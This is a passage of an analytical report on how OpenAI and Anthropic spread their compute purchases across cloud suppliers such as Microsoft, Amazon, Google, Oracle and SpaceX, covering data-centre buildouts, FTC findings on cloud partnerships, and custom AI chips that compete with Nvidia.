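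| January 2025 | Microsoft could take each new contract or let it go | Microsoft could refuse API sales |
| October 2025 | OpenAI could choose any supplier, but had to buy $250bn from Azure | Microsoft could refuse most API sales |
| April 2026 | OpenAI could choose any supplier | OpenAI could sell anywhere, with Azure first |

OpenAI began acting on the last of these freedoms before the April amendment granted it. In February 2026, while Azure still had exclusive rights to the API, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would build a service with Amazon for running its models on Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI applications. Amazon also became the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's system for managing teams of AI agents. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, reports that Microsoft hinted it might dispute the deal but did not sue, and thinks the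 amendment formally approved what was already happening. Microsoft had good reason to avoid a fight, because OpenAI accounted for 45% of its $625bn backlog of cloud orders.

### The new contracts

Google was already supplying OpenAI with cloud services in 2025, and OpenAI had reportedly agreed to buy $300bn of computing from Oracle over about five years, according to RTÉ. In September 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named five more Stargate sites. Together with projects run by CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, these brought Stargate to about 7 gigawatts (GW) of planned capacity and more than $400bn of investment over three years, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025). For comparison, New York City's electricity demand peaks at about 11 GW.

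Amazon returned as a supplier in November 2025 with a seven-year, $38bn contract, six days after Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. The February 2026 deal added $100bn over eight years, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI and Amazon Announce $50 Billion Deal to Scale Enterprise AI*, and committed OpenAI to using 2 GW of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Amazon agreed to invest $50bn in OpenAI, $15bn at once and $35bn when certain conditions were met. It had paid the full amount by the end of July and owned roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. The investment equals about 36% of the $138bn OpenAI has promised to spend on Amazon's cloud, so Amazon is in effect financing part of its own sales.

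In August 2026 OpenAI signed its largest lease, for about 8 GW over 20 years at a site in Pike County, Ohio, which SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy will build, own and operate (OpenAI, 2026). The first 0.8 GW should be ready in 2028 and the rest by 2032. A month earlier, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) reported plans for a 3.2 GW data centre in Georgia. The $30bn price probably excludes most of the chips, since a site of that size would cost about four times as much at the cost per gigawatt of OpenAI's existing Texas site.

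Published totals for OpenAI's commitments vary widely. The Statesman's *Explained* cites a $1.4tn plan for data centres over eight years, which is a goal rather than a debt. PitchBook's *OpenAI The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait* (2026) counts more than $1.15tn in announced contracts, including agreements with chip companies. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cites a Financial Times report that a private company presentation from July 2026 projected about $856bn of spending on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. In February, OpenAI had given investors a target of about $600bn, though that figure may not have covered the same kinds of spending.

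The $856bn is the most useful of these figures for judging how much capacity OpenAI expects to need, because it covers a fixed period and comes from the company itself. It is still a forecast, and OpenAI prepared it for a computing deal.

### What exists by late 2026

Stargate's only operating US site is in Abilene, Texas, where the developer Crusoe began clearing land in May 2024. Oracle said in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts (MW) of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two were running by 1 November, bringing the site to 824 MW at a capital cost of $31.2bn. With cooling and other equipment, that is about 1.2 gigawatts of total power.

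The other six sites were at much earlier stages. The planned capacities below are for total power and come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), which draws much of its information from satellite images taken in early 2026. Later updates on two of the sites come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* and *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

| Site | Planned GW | Owner of the hardware | Progress in 2026 |
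|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Oracle | Probably complete by November |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Oracle | Under construction in September |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Oracle | First building due late in the year |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Oracle | Foundation work by March |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Oracle | Foundation work by February |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | SoftBank | No computing power online in July |
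| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | SoftBank | Some land cleared by February |

If none of the other six has started running since, about an eighth of the planned capacity exists. OpenAI also uses other companies' existing data centres, including Microsoft's, so Abilene is only part of its available capacity.

The new capacity has not always been reliable either. Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment, according to The Information, as cited in Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. In March 2026 OpenAI cancelled a plan to expand the site to 2.1 GW and chose to put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took over a 0.9 GW expansion next door. OpenAI had regained some of its pre-2019 freedom to turn down a supplier's offer.

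### Shortage or fear of Microsoft

The clearest evidence of a compute shortage comes from early 2023, soon after ChatGPT launched. In mid-January Altman texted Nadella that the only real reason to rush out a paid subscription was that "we are just so out of capacity". Two weeks later he reported that OpenAI had 6 million daily users, the most it could serve, and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up.

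Altman was writing to his supplier, so he had a reason to stress the shortage and no reason to mention any distrust. But the messages record a specific problem as it happened, and that problem persisted. When the terms changed in January 2025, heise online's *OpenAI may now also use cloud providers other than Microsoft* noted that Altman had complained several times about a lack of computing capacity.

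Exclusivity probably made the shortage worse. Without it, OpenAI could have asked Amazon and Google for processors in January 2023, although they might have had few to spare. Instead, it had to wait for Microsoft. The more likely danger was that Microsoft would, for its own reasons, build capacity more slowly than OpenAI wanted. OpenAI had little reason to expect a deliberate cut-off, since Microsoft was diverting processors to it from Microsoft's own researchers.

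Microsoft had reasons to turn down some demand for computing. In October 2025 Nadella told analysts that demand concentrated on computing alone was "not a long-term business we want to be in", and that Microsoft also had to fund its own research and models. He said he feels better the day after each time the company says no to some business, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. The $250bn Azure commitment would cover only 29% of the $856bn that OpenAI later projected through 2030, even if OpenAI spent all of it in that period. OpenAI would have needed other suppliers unless Microsoft had been willing to supply more than three times as much.

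There is less evidence that fear of Microsoft's control drove the change. Musk did write in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", and Microsoft executives discussed that perception the following month. In November 2023 Altman consulted Microsoft about OpenAI's new directors. But OpenAI's leaders don't express fear that Microsoft would withhold computing in any of their messages that GeekWire quotes. This is only weak evidence that they had no such fear, because Musk's lawyers chose the documents and Altman still needed Microsoft's money.

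OpenAI's later explanations fit both motives. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI had relied on a single compute provider three years earlier and that having several gave it "resilience and, critically, compute certainty". Two months later, OpenAI (2026) attributed the change to the scale and reliability that worldwide use requires, and to the need for different types of chip. Because OpenAI still buys from Microsoft, it would be unlikely to tell investors if it distrusted the company.

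OpenAI's behaviour suggests that it turned to other cloud providers because computing capacity was short. It kept buying from Microsoft on a very large scale, though it may have agreed to the $250bn partly to get Microsoft's consent to the new terms. It also bought from Google, a direct competitor in models. Selling through other clouds would not relieve a shortage of processors, but it would bring in more customers, which is reason enough to want it. OpenAI would very probably have diversified even if it had trusted Microsoft completely, though worry about Microsoft's control may have made it bargain harder over the contract.

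### From one supplier to several landlords

OpenAI is now much less exposed to a refusal by any single cloud company. PitchBook lists OpenAI commitments of $300bn to Oracle, $250bn to Microsoft, $138bn to Amazon and $22.4bn to CoreWeave. If these are treated as shares of OpenAI's cloud purchases, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is about 3,400, equivalent to about three suppliers of equal size. It was 10,000 when Microsoft was the only supplier. The calculation ignores the contracts' different lengths and leaves out Google and the SB Energy leases.

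OpenAI still relies on infrastructure that other companies own. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI had no debt and less than $750m of lease liabilities at the end of March 2026, and had spent only $46m on capital investment that quarter. It also reports about $665bn of purchase commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet as debt. Oracle and SoftBank own, or will own, the hardware at all seven US Stargate sites. In Grossman and Hart's terms, OpenAI has bought specific rights from more companies, but others still hold the residual rights.

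The greatest risk to OpenAI is now that it will be unable to pay for its computing, rather than that Microsoft will withhold consent. PitchBook puts the Oracle contract at $60bn a year from 2027 and OpenAI's net revenue that year at $53bn. OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50bn at the end of September 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). In the July presentation, OpenAI expected to spend $278bn more cash than it generates between 2026 and 2030.

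Investors have to cover that gap, and several of the largest are also suppliers. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank anchored the $122bn funding round that OpenAI closed in March 2026, and Microsoft took part. Any of them could put pressure on OpenAI by declining to invest again, even without restricting its supply of processors. OpenAI does not have to repay them, because they are shareholders, but it relies partly on their money to pay its cloud bills.

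OpenAI's landlord, SB Energy, has warned that it, in turn, relies substantially on OpenAI and that a decline in OpenAI's finances could seriously harm it, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*. OpenAI and SoftBank invested $1bn in SB Energy in January (OpenAI, 2026), and OpenAI also holds warrants, which are rights to buy SB Energy's shares at a set price.

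SB Energy is an unproven supplier, however. It had no data centre in operation when it filed to go public, and it warned that its projects might finish late or never, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing*. It reported a backlog of $439bn against 2025 revenue of $213.5m, and expects to recognise only about $1bn of that backlog as revenue within 24 months. OpenAI pays for the Ohio site only as SB Energy completes it, which limits OpenAI's financial loss from a delay, but a delay would still leave it short of computing capacity.

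Klein and colleagues' argument about specific investments suggests that leasing could work reasonably well here. Many AI companies could use a data centre full of Nvidia processors, so neither landlord nor tenant is completely locked in, and Microsoft's move into the Abilene expansion shows that a replacement tenant can be available. But few companies could replace OpenAI as the tenant for 8 GW in Ohio. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant appears, including up to $105bn if the site sells for less than its value (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). OpenAI is developing its own chip with Broadcom but cannot use it at the site, which will use only Nvidia's AI hardware.

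## Anthropic's dependence on Amazon, Google and SpaceX

Anthropic had agreements with both Amazon and Google by the end of 2023, whereas OpenAI spent years with one main cloud provider before it signed with several. Amazon and Google had both invested in Anthropic and were developing their own models. Anthropic has since added Microsoft and SpaceX as suppliers, and they are also rivals. Losing any one of these suppliers would probably not stop Anthropic's work, but each could instead use the processors it supplies to Anthropic for its own models.

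### The main agreements

In October 2025 Google agreed to supply Anthropic with about 1 GW of computing on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips. Anthropic (2026) announced a larger TPU agreement with Google and Broadcom on 6 April 2026. Broadcom put the agreement at about 3.5 GW, starting in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. Two weeks later Anthropic (2026) promised Amazon more than $100bn over ten years for up to 5 GW, mostly on Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic was already using more than a million second-generation Trainium chips.

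Microsoft and Nvidia signed a $30bn agreement with Anthropic in November 2025. Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity* lists it alongside a $50bn plan to build infrastructure with the data-centre company Fluidstack. SpaceX became a supplier in May 2026. Anthropic also has smaller agreements, such as the six-year, $10bn contract for 133 MW in Norway that Forkast describes.

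| Supplier | Capacity | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Broadcom | About 1 GW of TPUs in 2026, and 3.5 GW more from 2027 | At least $121.3bn to Google |
| Amazon | Up to 5 GW, largely Trainium | At least $110.0bn |
| SpaceX | Nvidia processors at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II | Up to $120.5bn |
| Microsoft | Azure capacity with Nvidia processors | At least $44.9bn |
| Anthropic Direct | Data centres that partners run for Anthropic | $125.2bn in rent |

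*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the minimum sums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from the November 2026 amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus. These are take-or-pay commitments, meaning Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity.

Treating the first four rows as shares of Anthropic's cloud purchases gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of about 2,750, compared with about 3,400 for OpenAI. But Anthropic relies more on SpaceX in the near term than the totals suggest. The April agreement with Amazon averages about $10bn a year, while SpaceX will receive about $37bn a year, or $9.3bn a quarter, once it delivers everything. Anthropic's entire compute bill in the second quarter of 2026 was $5.6bn, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

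Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also shareholders. Amazon had invested $8bn before April 2026, added $5bn with the new agreement and may invest another $20bn. Even the full $25bn of new money would cover at most a quarter of what Anthropic promised to spend in return. Google had committed $2.55bn by the end of 2023, and Microsoft has also invested.

### Shortage and dependence as motives

Anthropic planned for tenfold growth in 2026. In May, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told developers that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). That rate means roughly tripling in a quarter, which is consistent with the rise in Anthropic's annualised revenue from about $9bn at the end of 2025 to more than $30bn by early April. Anthropic admitted that the growth was making Claude less reliable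 at busy times, and Amodei linked unpopular usage limits to the lack of compute. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes the company scrambling to meet demand it had not expected.

In the prospectus it filed in October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic also warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs", as quoted by Forlini, and might learn enough about its business to help them compete with it. Such risk warnings are routine, so they are weak evidence on their own.

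Anthropic's actions before the 2026 surge are better evidence of concern about dependence. It had spent years on software that lets Claude run on different companies' chips, and it announced its $50bn infrastructure plan in November 2025, when it still expected much slower growth. Concern about dependence could explain both, but so could the hope of cheaper computing. The shortage explains the size and haste of the 2026 agreements much better than concern about dependence does. If Anthropic had feared its rivals above all, it probably would not have rented so much from SpaceX on terms that let either side leave at 90 days' notice.

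### What the FTC staff found in the contracts

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, has seen more information about these partnerships than any other outsider. In January 2024 it used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act to order Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Anthropic to answer questions about their business. The companies supplied information until that September. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. To protect trade secrets, the staff attributed many findings only to "at least one" partnership, so some may not concern Anthropic.

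All three partnerships gave the cloud companies significant equity and some revenue-sharing rights. Press reports cited by the staff indicate that Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no voting rights, so their stakes do not give them the kind of veto that Microsoft used when OpenAI wanted to restructure.

The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud, an arrangement the staff call circular spending. In 2023 Anthropic promised to spend $4bn with Amazon over five years, as much as Amazon's first investment, and at least $3bn with Google. One cloud company noted in internal documents that it was risking little, because it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner could not pay.

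The agreements gave the cloud companies different rights of consultation and control. At least one let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. More than one restricted the developer's dealings with other clouds, and at least one effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model through its own API before it was available on the partner's cloud.

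The findings on sensitive information are the most relevant to dependence. One cloud company could see its partner's weekly revenue and customer numbers. One document described a partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting AI's infrastructure needs. At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them, which is a form of distillation. At least one regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. A supplier with this view has less reason to treat its partner well once its own model is competitive.

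Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voted to publish the study but dissented from its fifth section, which discusses how the partnerships might affect access to inputs, switching costs and the use of confidential information. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that section speculation. The staff had examined only five companies in less than a year and had excluded analysis of the effects on competition from the report's scope. He advised readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

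Later events partly support Ferguson. The disputed section cites a press report that moving to Trainium could lock Anthropic in by making it harder to use other clouds or lease its own data centres. Less than two years later, Anthropic was doing both on an enormous scale. But Ferguson's dissent did not dispute the staff's account of the contract terms, and he considered that account valuable. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether the cloud firms have used their partners' secrets to compete with them.

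### Running Claude on several kinds of chip

Anthropic avoided being locked in to one supplier's chips partly through engineering. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and instructions for combining them with each piece of text. In principle, Anthropic can copy the parameters from a Trainium server to a TPU or an Nvidia processor and get the same model.

The difficulty is in the software between the recipe and the chip. Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia's processors, and Amazon's Neuron works only with Amazon's AI chips, so engineers need a separate version of the lowest-level code for each kind of chip. They also have to divide a large model among many chips because it does not fit on one. The best division depends on each chip's memory and how quickly the chips can exchange results, so one that suits TPUs may waste time on Trainium.

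Then they have to test the result. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, which can occasionally change the next word the model produces and therefore the words that follow. Customers who send the same request to Claude on Amazon's cloud and on Google's expect answers of the same quality, so Anthropic has to look for systematic differences between versions. It also has to repeat much of this work whenever it changes a model's design or a supplier releases a new generation of chips.

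Serving customers is easier to spread across different kinds of chips than training is. Each request is fairly small and independent, so Anthropic can send it to any chips with spare capacity. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly combine their results and must keep pace with one another, so mixing different kinds is impractical. Anthropic has built what it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer" to decide which work goes to which chips. It told investors that this took "years of significant investment", according to Forlini, but did not publish the cost separately.

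OpenAI's move to Azure gives a rough idea of how long such changes take. OpenAI agreed to the move in July 2019, and the FTC staff found a change to its public code labelled "move to azure" from December 2020, 17 months later. The label alone does not show that the work took that long, and moving between clouds is different from moving between chips. A developer that wants to leave both Amazon and Trainium has to do both, because Amazon offers the chip only through its own cloud.

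Code written for Amazon's Trainium chips is of little use elsewhere, so Anthropic is exposed to hold-up, in which Amazon raises its price because Anthropic can't easily switch. Having a version that works on Google's TPUs limits how much more Amazon could charge. Anthropic's own stated reasons for using several kinds of chip are that it can match each job to the chip that does it best and that it gains "greater resilience".

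Amazon has also made investments specific to Anthropic. Anthropic helps Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, develop future generations of Trainium, with the stated aim of improving the hardware for machine learning. The FTC staff found that such work can produce chips that suit a developer's models, and one participant credited it with better performance for the price. Amazon would find it harder to replace Anthropic with an equally good customer for Trainium the more closely the chip fits Claude.

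### SpaceX as a seller of compute

SpaceX had computing capacity to rent because it struggled to use its first large AI data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia processors of several types. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX rented out the site because of mismatched chips and delays in the connections between Colossus 1 and its other data centres. The site appealed to Anthropic because it could use all of the capacity within a month.

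The first deal was fairly safe for Anthropic, because SpaceX was unlikely to want Colossus 1 back for its Grok models. But the agreements soon included part of Colossus II, and by June they covered about 325,000 processors. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus as saying that the company was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, so Anthropic and SpaceX both want the processors there for their own models.

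Musk wrote in May that the short term of the lease "was our request, not Anthropic's". SpaceX's lawyers then used the exit clause to argue that the company did not have to publish the contracts. They told the US securities regulator that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or to SpaceX's own models, as Cape Fear Advisors reports. SpaceX had reason to exaggerate how easy this would be, because it needed to show that it did not depend on Anthropic. The statement is still unusually clear about what a supplier would do if such a contract ended.

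Musk also gave a personal reason for the deal. In a post quoted in Neowin's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus Supercomputer to solve Claude compute crunch* (2026), he wrote that he had spent time with Anthropic's senior staff to learn how they make sure Claude is "good for humanity", and was impressed. A supplier that chooses customers by their values can change its mind about them, and Anthropic cannot prevent that by contract.

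SpaceX has become a substantial cloud business. The start-up Reflection AI will pay it $150m a month through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). Google can also leave at 90 days' notice from 2027, though Musk says it wants more capacity (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). Musk also says Anthropic wants another 10 GW (Seyfferth, 2026, *Musk*), which would be more than 30 times the capacity of Colossus 1. Musk has shares and computing capacity to sell, so his claims about what customers want are weaker evidence than a signed contract.

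### What each supplier would lose

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of Anthropic's four cloud suppliers has a 5% chance of withdrawing in any given year, and that their decisions are unrelated. The chance that at least one withdraws is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The chance that all four withdraw in the same year is 0.05⁴, or about one in 160,000. Under these assumptions, Anthropic is more likely to lose some of its capacity than it would be with one supplier, but much less likely to lose all of it.

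In practice the decisions are related, because all four companies develop AI models. If compute suddenly became more valuable, each would have a reason to keep more of it at the same time. The other suppliers would then have little to spare just when Anthropic needed to replace what it had lost. Anthropic has been short of capacity for much of 2026. Its take-or-pay commitments also limit its ability to switch suppliers, since it must keep paying Amazon and Google even if it finds a better offer elsewhere.

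Much therefore depends on what each supplier would lose, and Amazon would probably lose the most. It would lose at least $110bn of sales, reduce the value of its shares in Anthropic and lose the main user of a chip that few others have built their software around. More than 100,000 of its customers use Claude through Bedrock, and some might follow Claude to another cloud.

Google would lose even more in committed sales, and it is also a shareholder. But it could immediately use the TPUs for its own Gemini models, which compete directly with Claude. The incentive to foreclose that Besanson describes grows with the number of customers a supplier could win from its rival, so it is probably stronger for Google than for Amazon. Google has so far responded to Anthropic's growth by selling it more computing capacity.

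Microsoft has the smallest contract of the four, and it relies on Claude for some of its Copilot products. If Microsoft withheld servers, it would risk losing the models it sells to its customers.

Of the three suppliers, SpaceX has the least long-run reason to keep supplying Anthropic. It has no reported stake in the company, its equipment suits many other customers, and the contracts let it leave without penalty. In the short run, leaving would hurt SpaceX more than its lawyers' letter suggests. Anthropic supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google and Reflection AI together pay SpaceX only about a third of what Anthropic will pay at full delivery. SpaceX also owns Cursor, whose programmers use Claude. If SpaceX gave notice at the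 first opportunity, the two agreements would end in early April and late May 2027, leaving Anthropic a few months to replace its most expensive source of computing.

None of these companies could cut Anthropic off without hurting itself, so a complete cut-off is unlikely. But a supplier could deliver new capacity late or give its own researchers the newest chips first, with much less harm to itself. The prospectus warns of this kind of treatment, and having four suppliers gives Anthropic limited protection from it when all of them are short of capacity.

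Since about September 2026, Anthropic has been signing leases under a project it calls Anthropic Direct, with partners that find the land and power and run the data centres on its behalf. It expects the project to reduce its dependence on competitors and bring "long-term economic advantages". Anthropic will own little of this infrastructure. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482m on property and equipment, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4bn of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*.

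Leasing chips from a company without a rival model changes who controls them. Epoch AI describes a $34.5bn loan for more than 1 GW of TPUs, in which a special-purpose company owns the chips, Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, and Broadcom supports $30bn of the debt if Anthropic defaults. Google cannot simply take those chips back for Gemini, but it controls the design of the next generation. Anthropic will need several more generations, since some of its power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases.

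## Custom chips and dependence on Nvidia

An AI developer that changes cloud providers may still depend on the same chip supplier. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, SpaceX's Colossus sites and Microsoft's Azure all rely heavily on Nvidia processors. Nvidia has about 86% of the market, according to Akimitsu. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have each designed an AI chip that can do some of this work, but all five still use Nvidia's processors.

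### Why buyers depend on Nvidia

Nvidia's processors perform well at almost every kind of AI work, in both training and running models. A cloud provider rarely knows what its customers will run in three years, so it has good reason to buy chips that can handle any model. A custom chip suits a narrower range of work and may lose much of its value if model designs change.

Competitors have to match Nvidia's networking as well as its chips, because the many processors that share a large model sit idle when the connections between them are slow. Nvidia therefore sells complete racks, such as the Vera Rubin NVL72, which links 72 processors closely enough for them to work almost as one.

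Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, makes it harder to switch to other chips. Engineers have spent almost two decades writing and tuning CUDA routines for the calculations in AI models. Most developers use these routines indirectly, through PyTorch, a free toolkit that Meta created, so anyone who offers a different chip has to make PyTorch run well on it. Until October 2026, two popular programs for running models, SGLang and vLLM, worked on Google's TPUs only through Google's toolkit, JAX. New versions work directly with PyTorch, mostly without rewriting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. They make it easier to run models without CUDA but help less with training.

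When chips are scarce, Nvidia decides who gets them first. *Meta and Google announce new in-house AI chips* (Sloan, 2024) reported a waiting list of several months for Nvidia's best processor. By November 2026, Nvidia's newest system was going to CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A developer whose cloud provider is further back in the queue may have to train its next model on slower chips.

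### The profit on Nvidia's chips

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8bn in the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. It reported a gross margin of 74.8% and an operating profit of $77.5bn. For every $100 customers paid, the products cost Nvidia about $25, research and other operating expenses took about $8, and about $67 remained as operating profit.

The largest cloud and internet companies, known as hyperscalers, accounted for $60.1bn of that revenue. If Nvidia earned its average margin on those sales, they produced about $45bn of gross profit in one quarter. That is the most these buyers could have saved together by using custom chips instead, and they would have saved less after paying their own engineers and a design partner. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71% or 72% in the following quarter. If more expensive components are the reason, custom chips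 will cost more to make as well.

### From voice search to a chip business

Google's engineers had discussed special chips for their data centres since 2006, but at first they saw little need because the few programs that could use such chips ran almost free on spare capacity. They changed their minds in 2013, after a forecast that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centres to recognise their speech. Doing this with conventional processors would be very expensive. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the urgent project that followed. Google wanted a chip that would run trained models with ten times the performance per dollar of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip Nvidia sells.

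Google designed, built and deployed its first TPU in 15 months, and was using it by 2015. To save time, its engineers made the chip plug into existing servers as a GPU does, and left out circuits for skipping unnecessary calculations. The chip worked mainly with 8-bit whole numbers, which are precise enough for running many models. Multiplying them can take a sixth of the energy and chip area needed to multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers.

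On average, the TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast as an Nvidia K80 or an Intel processor of the same period, and 30 to 80 times as efficient per watt. These results came from six of Google's own programs, which were the kind of work the chip was designed to do. The K80 also performed badly under Google's strict limits on response time, and was only slightly faster than the Intel processor. Nvidia has since added low-precision arithmetic to its own chips, so a custom chip is unlikely to have nearly as large an advantage today.

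Google now trains and runs its Gemini models on TPUs. In 2026 it introduced four new TPU systems, with separate designs for training and for running models (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). For years outside customers could use TPUs only by renting them in Google's cloud, but by July 2026 Google was building a business selling the hardware (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*).

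Google's TPUs began as a way to avoid a large internal bill and now compete with Nvidia for customers. By October Google had about 100 significant TPU customers and was offering the systems through Oracle and the infrastructure company Crux AI (Haranas, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, 2026). Anthropic had ordered several gigawatts of capacity. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, told investors in September that its TPU sales were twice those of the nearest hyperscaler, as reported by ServerNews in *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026).

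### The other four programmes

Amazon's Trainium programme is the closest in scale to Google's. Trainium chips both train and run models, and they handle most inference on Amazon's Bedrock service. Amazon's chip business had passed an annual revenue run rate of $25bn by August 2026, according to *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026). That figure also includes Graviton, a general-purpose processor, and Nitro, which handles networking and security.

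Amazon rents out its chips, so its revenue from them arrives over several years. In April its chief executive, Andy Jassy, estimated that a separate company selling the year's chips outright would have revenue of about $50bn a year (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This would be about 11% of Nvidia's current annualised revenue.

By the spring of 2026, customers had promised to spend more than $225bn on Trainium, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Most of this probably comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, given the size of their contracts with Amazon. In December, Amazon announced Trainium3SR, a system for running models. It also promised that Trainium4 would arrive in the second half of 2027 with ten times the computing power of Trainium3, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026). Earlier in the year, Amazon had promised that Trainium4 would have six times the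 performance on one low-precision format.

Microsoft and Meta have used their chips mostly for their own services. IBM's *The great AI chip rush* describes Microsoft's Maia as a family of chips for AI services across its cloud. Microsoft still trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model on Nvidia processors. Meta designed its chip, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA), largely for the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Custom chips suit this work because it is narrow, predictable and done at enormous volume. Meta told Sloan in 2024 that the benefit was handling its "specific workloads more efficiently". That same year, Meta was on course to own 350,000 Nvidia processors.

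OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, its first chip, in June 2026. OpenAI designed it to run language models, while Broadcom turned the design into a manufacturable chip and supplied the networking (OpenAI, 2026). Celestica builds the boards and racks. OpenAI planned to deploy the first chips at the end of 2026 and later expand to gigawatts of capacity at data centres run by Microsoft and others.

| Chip | Public start | Design partner | Main use | Scale in 2026 |
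|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | In service in 2015 | Broadcom | Training and running models | About 100 outside customers |
| Amazon Trainium | Announced in 2020 | Amazon's own Annapurna Labs | Training and running models | Over $225bn of commitments |
| Microsoft Maia | Announced in 2023 | Not available | Mainly running models | Not available |
| Meta MTIA | Announced in 2023 | Broadcom | Mainly recommendations and advertising | Not available |
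| OpenAI Jalapeño | Unveiled in June 2026 | Broadcom | Running models only | First deployment due by end of year |

OpenAI reported that Jalapeño does more work per watt than Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 processors and outperforms them when users need quick answers. According to the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, each chip can do fewer calculations per second than a GB300 but reads its memory about twice as fast. Memory speed matters because a model repeatedly reads its parameters from memory as it generates an answer. But OpenAI ran the performance tests itself, and Nvidia was shipping Vera Rubin, the successor to the GB200 and GB300, before Jalapeño's planned deployment.

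### How a firm makes a custom chip

1. Architects study the models that the chip will run. They decide how precise its arithmetic should be, how much memory it needs and how quickly it must exchange data with other chips.

2. Engineers describe the circuits in a specialised programming language and test them in simulation. They test heavily at this stage because nobody can edit a finished chip, and correcting a serious error may mean making a new version.

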